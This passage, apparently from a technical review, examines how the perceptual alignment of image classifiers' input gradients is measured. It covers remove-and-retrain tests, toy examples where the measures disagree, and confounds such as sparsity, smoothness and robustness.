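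### Removing pixels and retraining

In ordinary photographs, researchers don't know in advance which pixels are informative, but they can estimate this by removing some of them. If they blank the pixels with the largest gradients without retraining the classifier, accuracy may drop because useful information is gone or because the classifier has never seen images with holes. Remove-and-retrain, which Sara Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019, addresses this by training a new network on images with pixels removed. According to Shah and colleagues, the 2019 study found input gradients no better than a random ranking of the pixels.

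Shah and colleagues extended the procedure into a score called DiffROAR, which they compute in four steps:

1. Train a network and rank the pixel values of every image by the absolute value of the predicted class's logit gradient.
2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top $k\%$ of values and another that keeps only the bottom $k\%$, with everything else set to zero.
3. Train a new network of the same design on each copy.
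4. Subtract the second network's test accuracy from the first's:

$$\text{DiffROAR}(k)=\text{Acc}(\text{top }k\%)-\text{Acc}(\text{bottom }k\%).$$

A random ranking has an expected DiffROAR score of zero. Suppose an image has four pixels and there are two equally common classes. The first pixel always reveals the class, the second does so 80% of the time, and the other two are random. If the gradient's absolute values are $(0.9, 0.4, 0.1, 0.2)$, the top half contains the first two pixels and allows 100% accuracy. The bottom half allows only 50%, so the score is $+50$ points. If the values are $(0.1, 0.4, 0.2, 0.9)$, the top half allows 80% and the bottom half 100%, so the score is $-20$ points. It is negative because the most informative pixel has the smallest gradient.

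The table shows the results for four datasets. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and ImageNet-10 groups ImageNet photographs into ten broad classes.

| | Standard network | Adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, fully connected | Positive | Positive, about 10 to 30 points higher at $k=10\%$ |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | About the same as random for most $k$ | Positive |
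| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | Negative below about $k=40\%$ | Positive |
| ImageNet-10, ResNet-18 | Negative below about $k=40\%$ | Positive |

Training against larger perturbations increased the scores on all four datasets. With three other architectures and $k=20\%$, standard networks scored about $-5$, 2 and 1 points, while adversarially trained ones scored about 15. Gradients of the loss gave similar results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10. Adding the same function to every logit can't change the loss gradients, so such a function can't explain the difference between standard and robust networks.

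Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) had already used remove-and-retrain to compare standard and adversarially trained networks. According to Shah and colleagues, Kim and colleagues conjectured that adversarial training tilts the gradient towards the data manifold. Shah and colleagues found a much larger gap between the two kinds of network, across more datasets and architectures. They also doubt the conjecture, because it rests partly on a two-dimensional example whose result doesn't hold in higher dimensions.

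Retraining affects the conclusion for some networks. Without it, the ResNets gave the same qualitative result, but standard and robust fully connected networks both scored above zero.

Serrurier and colleagues used a different removal test, without retraining. They replaced groups of pixels and measured how well the total importance a map gave each group predicted the drop in the network's output. When random noise replaced the pixels on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.240 for the gradient of a 1-Lipschitz network and 0.004 for that of an ordinary one. With zeros, the correlations were 0.147 and 0.049. The 1-Lipschitz network did better both times, but its advantage depended heavily on what replaced the pixels.

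### How retraining can reward the wrong map

A high DiffROAR score shows that the pixels a map ranks highest are useful for classification, but not that the original classifier used them. Suppose huskies usually appear on snow, and a classifier recognizes them by the snow alone. A new network reaches 95% accuracy using only the dogs and 80% using only the backgrounds. A map that marks the dog scores $+15$ points, although it misrepresents the classifier, and an accurate map that marks the snow scores $-15$. The dog map would also match ClickMe better, since people would mark the dog.

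A real gradient could even produce such a map. Adding the same suitable function of the image to every logit can make the logit gradient trace the dog while the predictions still depend only on the snow. The map would match human perception and pass the retraining test. Blanking the snow and rerunning the original classifier would expose the problem, although the classifier's response to the unfamiliar blank area would complicate the result.

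Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the new networks learn the same features as the original. They cite evidence that networks of the same design tend to learn similar features, but the assumption still left the retraining results inconclusive, so they built BlockMNIST. The two experiments agree, which makes it more likely that robust gradients mark what the classifier uses.

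The pattern of holes can also reveal the class. If the top 10% of pixels trace the outline of a shoe, a new network can recognize the shoe from the shape of the remaining area, regardless of the pixel values inside it. Robust gradients tend to follow outlines, so this could inflate their scores. Shah and colleagues got the same results when they filled the holes with random noise instead of zeros, but the outline could still be visible in the noise. Training another network on the masks alone, with every remaining pixel set to white, would show how much of the accuracy comes from the masks' shape.

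Redundant information causes the opposite problem. If every pixel reveals the class equally well, the top-ranked and bottom-ranked halves give the same accuracy, so DiffROAR is zero for any map. Robust gradients may be especially likely to omit redundant pixels. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) studied two-layer networks trained with an objective similar to adversarial training. They prove that as the permitted change per pixel shrinks to zero and the network and dataset grow, training favours accurate classifiers whose gradients have a small sum of absolute values, balanced against a measure of complexity.

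For example, suppose two pixels show the same feature $s$, with values $2s$ and $s$. A linear classifier can recover $s$ with gradient $(0.5,0)$ or $(0,1)$. The first gradient has the smaller sum of absolute values, but its map leaves the second pixel blank, even though that pixel contains the same information. People might mark both pixels, and a new network could classify the images using either one. The map would score lower on both tests despite describing the classifier correctly.

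### What the sign of the gradient adds

Most of these tests use only the absolute value of the gradient, so they provide little information about image generation, which depends on the signs. Randomly flipping the signs of the gradient's entries would not change the DiffROAR score or the share of large entries in the null block.

Shah and colleagues also tried a signed version, which multiplies each gradient entry by the sign of the pixel value before ranking. Robust networks again did better than standard ones, although the gap was smaller on CIFAR-10 because the standard network improved. The signed ranking depends on how researchers prepare the images. If all pixel values are positive, it puts positive gradients above negative ones, so a pixel that strongly lowers the output ends up at the bottom. Subtracting the average image from every input would change the ranks, just as it can change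 the cosine between the gradient and the image.

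## Whether the measures agree and what they capture

The measures can disagree even when researchers know every relevant quantity exactly. Suppose an image has three pixels. The first is the signal, with a mean of 1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class. The second is a distractor, with a mean of 0 in both classes. These two pixels vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and the classes are equally common. The third pixel is 0 in every real image.

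Three classifiers each add up some of the pixels and choose the positive class if the total is above 0. Classifier A uses only the signal, B uses the signal and the distractor, and C uses the signal and the third pixel. The table compares their gradients at the image $x=(1,2,0)$, which belongs to the positive class.

| | A: (1, 0, 0) | B: (1, 1, 0) | C: (1, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the image | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
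| Share in the tangent space | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cosine with the gradient of the true class probability | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Absolute cosine with the density score of the class | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |

Each row ranks the classifiers differently.

### Where the rankings come from

The image has length $\sqrt5$, so its cosine with B is $3/(\sqrt2\sqrt5)=0.95$. B scores high only because the distractor happens to be bright. For the image $(1,-2,0)$, B's cosine would be −0.32, while A's would still be 0.45.

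Real images vary only in the first two pixels, so the tangent space is the plane of those pixels. A and B lie entirely in this plane, while half of C's squared length lies outside it. The share of squared length in the plane doesn't depend on whether a direction is related to the class, so B scores as well as A.

The true class probability comes from comparing the two normal distributions. The difference between their log densities is

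$$-\frac{(x_1-1)^2}{2}+\frac{(x_1+1)^2}{2}=2x_1,$$

so the ideal classifier's gradient always points along $(1,0,0)$. B and C both have a cosine of $1/\sqrt2$ with it. This measure penalizes B for using the distractor exactly as much as it penalizes C for using a pixel that never varies.

The density score of the positive class is $(1-x_1,\,-x_2,\,0)$, which equals $(0,-2,0)$ here. The signal is already at the class mean, so the only way to make the image more typical is to reduce the distractor. The ideal gradient is therefore at right angles to the density score. B's signed cosine is −0.71, because following its gradient would make the distractor even more unusual. B would come last instead of first if the measure kept the sign.

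B is also the least accurate of the three, at 76%. A and C make the same prediction for every real image and are right 84% of the time. C's fault matters only when someone alters the third pixel. If distances for misclassified images count as negative, the average distance to the decision boundary is 1 for A and 0.71 for B and C.

B would have a perfect cosine of 1 with another reference. One of the training directions that Ganz and colleagues used leads from the image to the mean of another class. From $x$ to the mean of the negative class, this step is $(-2,-2,0)$. The gradients towards the negative class are those in the table with their signs reversed, and their cosines with the step are 0.71 for A, 1 for B and 0.5 for C.

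There is a limit to how much some of these measures can disagree. If a reference $r$ lies in the tangent space, only the part of the gradient $v$ inside that space contributes to their product, so

$$\cos(v,r)^2\le T(x),$$

where $T(x)$ is the gradient's share in the tangent space. C has a share of 0.5, so its cosine with any such reference can't exceed 0.71. On CIFAR-10, a gradient with the chance share of 4.2% could have a cosine of at most 0.20 with any reference in the estimated tangent space. Measures that use such references will all give low values to a gradient that lies mostly outside the space. They can still disagree widely about gradients that lie mostly inside it, as they do about A and B.

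### Comparisons on real classifiers

No published study seems to have applied all the main measures to the same classifiers, and partial comparisons have given mixed results. The gradient's cosine similarity with the image and its cosine similarity with the shortest step to another class ranked networks alike on CIFAR-10, but not on every dataset. The Inception Score and FID hardly agreed on which energy-based models were best.

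Srinivas and colleagues measured off-manifold robustness and LPIPS similarity to the density score on the same CIFAR-10 networks, and conclude that the two correlate well. The correlation holds only until similarity peaks. Beyond the peak, in the region they call "excessive robustness", similarity drops while sensitivity to changes outside the tangent space continues to fall. A very robust network can therefore score well on off-manifold robustness and badly on similarity.

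Srinivas and Fleuret connected the density view with a pixel-removal test, which removes the pixels that a map ranks as unimportant and measures how accuracy changes. They compared an ordinary network with one trained to fit its implicit density model to real images (score matching), one trained to worsen that fit, and one trained with a penalty on the size of its gradient. The score-matched and gradient-penalized networks had the most accurate maps, and the network trained to worsen the fit had the least accurate.

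However, gradients from the score-matched and gradient-penalized networks also explained the ordinary network's behaviour better than its own gradients did, which makes the test harder to interpret. A map from a different network can't contain information about the ordinary network's particular weights, so it can only do better by identifying pixels that matter for classifying such images in general, or by containing less noise. A map's score on the test therefore partly reflects general information about the images.

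LPIPS agrees with human judgments in one related setting. *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021) starts from one image and changes it until a network represents it the same way as a second, target image. If the network's representations match human perception, the result should also look like the target to people. Online workers matched such results to their targets, and LPIPS was used to do the same matching automatically. Both methods ranked the networks similarly on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Because these are ordinary comparisons between images, the agreement supports using LPIPS on altered photographs more than on gradient maps.

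Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?*, made the broadest comparison, although most of their metrics don't involve gradients. They collected results comparing vision networks with brain recordings, human errors and human judgments of similarity. Across 80 networks and 69 metrics, the average correlation between two metrics was only 0.198. They also included the similarity between networks' maps and the human importance maps from ClickMe. Among 42 networks with complete results, this similarity wasn't significantly correlated with any other metric.

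ClickMe similarity may still be moderately correlated with other metrics, because the analysis could have missed correlations of that size. Ahlert and colleagues tested many pairs of metrics, so they used a strict significance threshold of 0.0009. With 42 networks, a correlation has to be about 0.5 to pass it. The low average has at least two possible explanations. The metrics may capture different aspects of human vision, or some of them may be unreliable. Ahlert and colleagues favour the first, assuming that the metrics are sound.

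They also found that the method of combining metrics matters. When they averaged ranks instead of scores, the new ordering had a correlation of 0.47 with the old one. Gradient measures would be at least as hard to combine. A typical cosine with the shortest step on CIFAR-10 is 0.04, while a human alignment value can exceed 1, so a plain average would mostly reflect whichever measure varied most.

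### Energy-based models on six benchmarks

Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, varied how much a network learns about images in general and compared the results with people on six benchmarks. They trained joint energy-based models to maximize

$$(1-\alpha)\log p(y|x)+\alpha\,c\,\log p(x),$$

averaged over the training images. The factor $c$ balances the influence of the two terms. With $\alpha=0$ the network only learns to classify, and with $\alpha=1$ it only learns the density of images. The researchers trained networks of the same design at 11 values of $\alpha$.

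| Benchmark | What the network should share with people | Best $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| Human importance maps (ClickMe) | The regions that matter for recognition | 0.3 |
| Gloss | How glossy a surface looks | 0.5 |
| Distorted image patches | Which patch looks closer to the original | 0.6 |
| Altered photographs | Which images they misclassify | About 0.5–0.6 |
| Conflicting shape and texture | A preference for shape | About 0.5–0.6 |
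| Ambiguous CIFAR-10 images | The spread of answers across classes | 0.8 |

The best $\alpha$ differs considerably between benchmarks, and Chang Ortega and colleagues conclude that human alignment is "not a single scalar property". They suggest that a low $\alpha$ works best for importance maps because people attend to what separates the classes, while a high one works best for uncertainty because people hesitate over unusual images. They acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the results.

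Some density learning improved on pure classification, which is the informative part of the claim that neither extreme is ever best. The other extreme, $\alpha=1$, can hardly do well on benchmarks that require classification, because the network never learns which logit belongs to which class. The optimum for shape is also unclear. Chang Ortega and colleagues place it at about 0.5 to 0.6, but they also report that the preference for shape rose steadily with $\alpha$. Since people choose shape about 96% of the time and the best networks only about 70%, a steady rise would put the optimum near the upper end of the range.

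The importance-map result is the most relevant to gradients, but it doesn't use plain input gradients. The ImageNet networks classify a compressed version of each image, and the researchers used a pretrained autoencoder's decoder to map the networks' sensitivity back to pixels. A decoder produces image-like patterns, which may make any map look more structured. All the networks shared the same decoder, though, so the decoder alone can't explain why $\alpha=0.3$ did best.

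This experiment suggests how two gradient measures could disagree. The density term trains $\nabla S$, the gradient of the summed class evidence, to match the density score, so similarity to that score would probably be highest at a larger $\alpha$ than the 0.3 that best matched human importance maps. Chang Ortega and colleagues didn't measure this similarity.

### Sparsity

Robust training changes several general features of a gradient, and each of them could move a measure without making the gradient more meaningful. One is sparsity. For a small change $\delta$, the output changes by approximately $\langle v,\delta\rangle$. The largest possible effect depends on the limit that training places on the attacker:

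$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\epsilon}\langle v,\delta\rangle=\epsilon\sum_i|v_i|,\qquad \max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}\langle v,\delta\rangle=\epsilon\|v\|_2.$$

When an attack is limited separately at each pixel, the attacker can change every pixel with a nonzero gradient entry by the full amount allowed. Training against such attacks therefore penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, which tends to push small entries to zero. Limiting the total Euclidean size of the change doesn't have this effect.

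Lunk and colleagues tested this on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. Stronger training with per-pixel limits produced sparser gradients. On CIFAR-10, even a weak limit that barely affected accuracy had a visible effect. One of their measures was the share of entries below a fixed threshold, which also rises if the whole gradient simply shrinks. They therefore also used Hoyer sparsity, which doesn't depend on the gradient's size:

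$$H(v)=\frac{\sqrt D-\|v\|_1/\|v\|_2}{\sqrt D-1}.$$

Hoyer sparsity rose too. It did not rise when they trained networks against attacks with a Euclidean limit.

In the three-pixel example, Hoyer sparsity is 1 for A and 0.43 for both B and C. The cosine with the ideal gradient gives the same ranking, although sparsity uses no information about the classes. The rankings match only because the signal occupies a single pixel. A gradient of $(0,1,0)$, which is nonzero only at the distractor, would also have a sparsity of 1.

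Sparsity could still affect results on real images. People may prefer a map with fewer stray dots, and a method that ranks pixels may benefit if irrelevant entries become exactly zero. But sparsity doesn't explain why similarity to the density score rose in the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks of Srinivas and colleagues, which used a Euclidean limit. It also doesn't explain why the 65 students preferred smoothed maps.

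### Smoothness

A smooth gradient will tend to resemble photographs, density scores and human importance maps more than a grainy one does, even if it marks the wrong object. By a rough calculation, smoothness alone could quadruple the share of a gradient that lies in the autoencoder's 128-dimensional tangent space. Averaging two-by-two blocks of pixels reduces the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image to 768, so one can think of a smooth image as lying in a 768-dimensional space. If the tangent space lies entirely within that space, a random smooth gradient would have an average share of $128/768=17\%$ in the tangent space, compared with 4.2% for an unrestricted random gradient.

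The same applies to the cosine with the image. If the image and a random gradient both lie in the smooth space, their absolute cosine averages about $\sqrt{2/(768\pi)}=0.029$. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks of Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues averaged 0.031, and the standard ones 0.008, so the whole difference could come from smoothness. This calculation only shows that the explanation is plausible, because it treats all smooth directions as equally likely, which isn't true of photographs. Smoothness doesn't explain their signed cosine of 0.041 with the shortest step to another class, because even smooth random directions average zero on a signed measure.

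Smoothness also matters for human alignment more generally. Chang Ortega and colleagues cite Wolff and colleagues (2026), who found that blurring an ordinary classifier's input images partly reproduced the apparent advantages of generative models in shape preference and human alignment. Those advantages could still be real, since human vision may also rely less on fine detail.

### Robustness itself

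Many researchers support a new measure by showing that it rises with robustness. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, show why this is weak evidence about perception. They use the match between an image and its gradient to estimate robustness without running attacks. They take the gradient of the loss, discard some of its entries, smooth the result and extract its edges, then measure how well these edges coincide with those in the image.

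Wang and colleagues applied the method to 38 systems, including classifiers and models that answer questions about images. Within each group of comparable systems, they checked whether the edge match and an attack-based test agreed on which system in each pair was more robust. With randomly chosen public images, the two measures agreed on 83.7% of pairs on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Using the known order of a few systems to adjust the settings raised this to 85.4%. Some of these evaluations used only ten images per system.

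The method doesn't use human judgments, yet it tracks robustness well. A new measure of perceptual alignment that also tracks robustness may therefore capture little more than overlapping edges. A more demanding test would compare networks that are equally robust and check whether the measure predicts whose gradients people find better aligned.

Wang and colleagues also scrambled the positions of each gradient's entries. This left sparsity unchanged but substantially reduced the agreement with attack-based tests, so sparsity alone can't explain their result. Scrambling destroys both smoothness and the match with the image, so it can't separate their effects. Pairing each gradient with a different photograph, as suggested earlier, would separate them.

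### Robust classifiers that disagree with people about categories

A classifier whose gradients look right to people can still put images in the wrong categories. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, looked for such failures in four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers. They searched for images on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed, such as one that the first classified as a lion and the second as a race car.

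To keep the images recognizable, Reznik and colleagues searched BigGAN's outputs instead of changing pixels directly. Their search algorithm repeatedly generated a batch of candidates and moved towards the more successful ones, without using gradients. They produced 1,008 images from eight classes. Sixty people recruited online chose between the two disputed classes for each image they saw, which gave ten answers per image and 10,080 in total.

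Each classifier matched people's answers 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the images made to target it, while guessing would give 50%. The majority answer of the other participants predicted an individual's answer much more often, 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers stayed near 50% even on images where all ten people agreed.

The design partly determines this result. The two targeted classifiers always favoured opposite answers, so each human answer matched exactly one of them. Average agreement across the four classifiers therefore had to be 50%, however human-like they were. One classifier could still have matched people far better than the others. When simulated answers followed one classifier's probabilities, that classifier agreed with 85.5% to 87.9% of them. The near-chance figures therefore show only that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others.

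Classifiers that the images did not target give a better estimate of the gap between classifiers and people. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 other robust ImageNet classifiers on all the images. On average, these classifiers matched individual people's answers 67.3% of the time, while two people matched each other 81.3% of the time. The researchers chose the images because robust classifiers disagreed about them, so these figures don't describe ordinary photographs. Still, people found most of the images fairly clear, while the classifiers had more trouble.

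Across the 17 classifiers, agreement with people did not correlate significantly with the classifiers' size, their accuracy on ordinary images or their accuracy under attack. With so few classifiers, all of them highly robust, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. It also can't show whether robust classifiers match people better than standard ones do.

These findings limit what we can conclude from aligned gradients. Adversarial training constrains a classifier only within a small distance of its training images, so it doesn't directly constrain the boundaries between classes further away. A gradient is even more local because it describes how the output changes around a single image. It shows which change would make the image more dog-like to the classifier, but not how dog-like an image has to be before the classifier labels it a dog.

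In the three-pixel example, suppose people choose the positive class when the first pixel is above 0, and a classifier does so when that pixel is above 1.5. The logit difference is $2x_1$ for people and $2x_1-3$ for the classifier, so both have the same gradient, $(2,0,0)$, at every image. Every measure based on the direction of this gradient therefore gives the classifier a perfect match with people, even though they disagree on 34% of images.

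Conversely, two classifiers can make identical predictions but have very different logit gradients, as Srinivas and Fleuret showed. Perceptual alignment of gradients is therefore separate from agreement about categories. The experiments of Gaziv and colleagues are consistent with this, because changes that follow a robust network's gradient can make people see the target class even if the network and people draw the boundary in different places.

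### Five properties and the measures closest to them

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the property it is named after. To assess it, researchers usually check that a measure agrees more with other measures of the same property than with measures of different ones. For perceptual alignment, they must first decide which property they mean, and the literature contains at least five candidates.

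| Property | Closest measures | What else can raise the result |
|---|---|---|
| Natural appearance | FID; ratings of realism; ratings of gradient maps | Realistic seeds; favourable display settings |
| Recognizable class change | People naming the class in altered images; Inception Score; cosine with the shortest step to another class | A small choice of answers; a judging network with the same weaknesses |
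| On-manifold direction | Share in the tangent space; off-manifold robustness; similarity to the density score; cosine with the image | Smoothness |
| Closeness to the ideal classifier's gradient | Cosine with the difference between density scores | Smoothness; a favourable choice of noise level |
| Marking of relevant regions | Match with human importance maps; gradient on a known uninformative region; pixel removal | Blur; sparsity; objects near the centre |

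Some of these matches are looser than others. FID measures natural appearance only to the extent that its features reflect what people notice. *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which metrics like FID agreed best with human judgments when they used features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels. With features from SimCLRv2, another such network, they had almost no correlation with human judgments. The Inception Score belongs under class change because it mostly rewards confident labels, not realism.

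Ratings of gradient maps don't fit any of the five properties well. The 65 students' ratings probably reflect how clean and coherent a map looks.

Similarity to the density score is better treated as a measure of on-manifold direction than of closeness to the ideal classifier's gradient, because the density score and that gradient can be at right angles, as in the three-pixel example. In research on reconstructing images with generators, *Discriminator Feature-based Inference by Recycling the Discriminator of GANs* (2018) argues that LPIPS is suitable for measuring faithfulness to a particular image, and FID for measuring image quality. By the same reasoning, a good LPIPS value shows that a gradient map resembles the chosen reference, but does not show whether that reference was the right one.

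The cosine with the image is the loosest match. In an early version of their study, Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues gave the example of telling a 3 from a 5. The lower halves of the two digits are similar, so a useful gradient should concentrate on the upper half, but the cosine with the image is higher for a gradient that covers the whole digit. The shortest step to the other class includes only the parts that need to change, so it is closer to a recognizable class change.

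The last property can mean three things, because a region can be relevant to people, to the task or to the classifier. Human importance maps show which regions are relevant to people. Removing pixels and retraining estimates which regions are relevant to the task, while removing pixels without retraining comes closest to showing which are relevant to the classifier. In the earlier husky example, the dog is relevant to people, the dog and the snow are relevant to the task, and only the snow is relevant to the classifier.

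Existing experiments can't easily tell the five properties apart because most of them compare standard networks with robust ones, or vary the strength of robust training. This tends to change smoothness, robustness and several of the properties at once, so most measures rise together whatever they capture. Networks that resemble B and C would be more informative. Researchers could create a network like B by training it robustly on photographs whose backgrounds predict the class, and then test it on photographs whose backgrounds don't. Its gradients should be smooth and lie largely in the tangent space, but part of them would mark the background. Like many standard networks, one resembling C would classify ordinary photographs as well as a robust network but react to fine noise that never occurs in them. A measure of on-manifold direction should be higher for the network like B than for the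 one like C, whereas a measure of relevant regions should be lowered for the network like B because its gradients mark the background.
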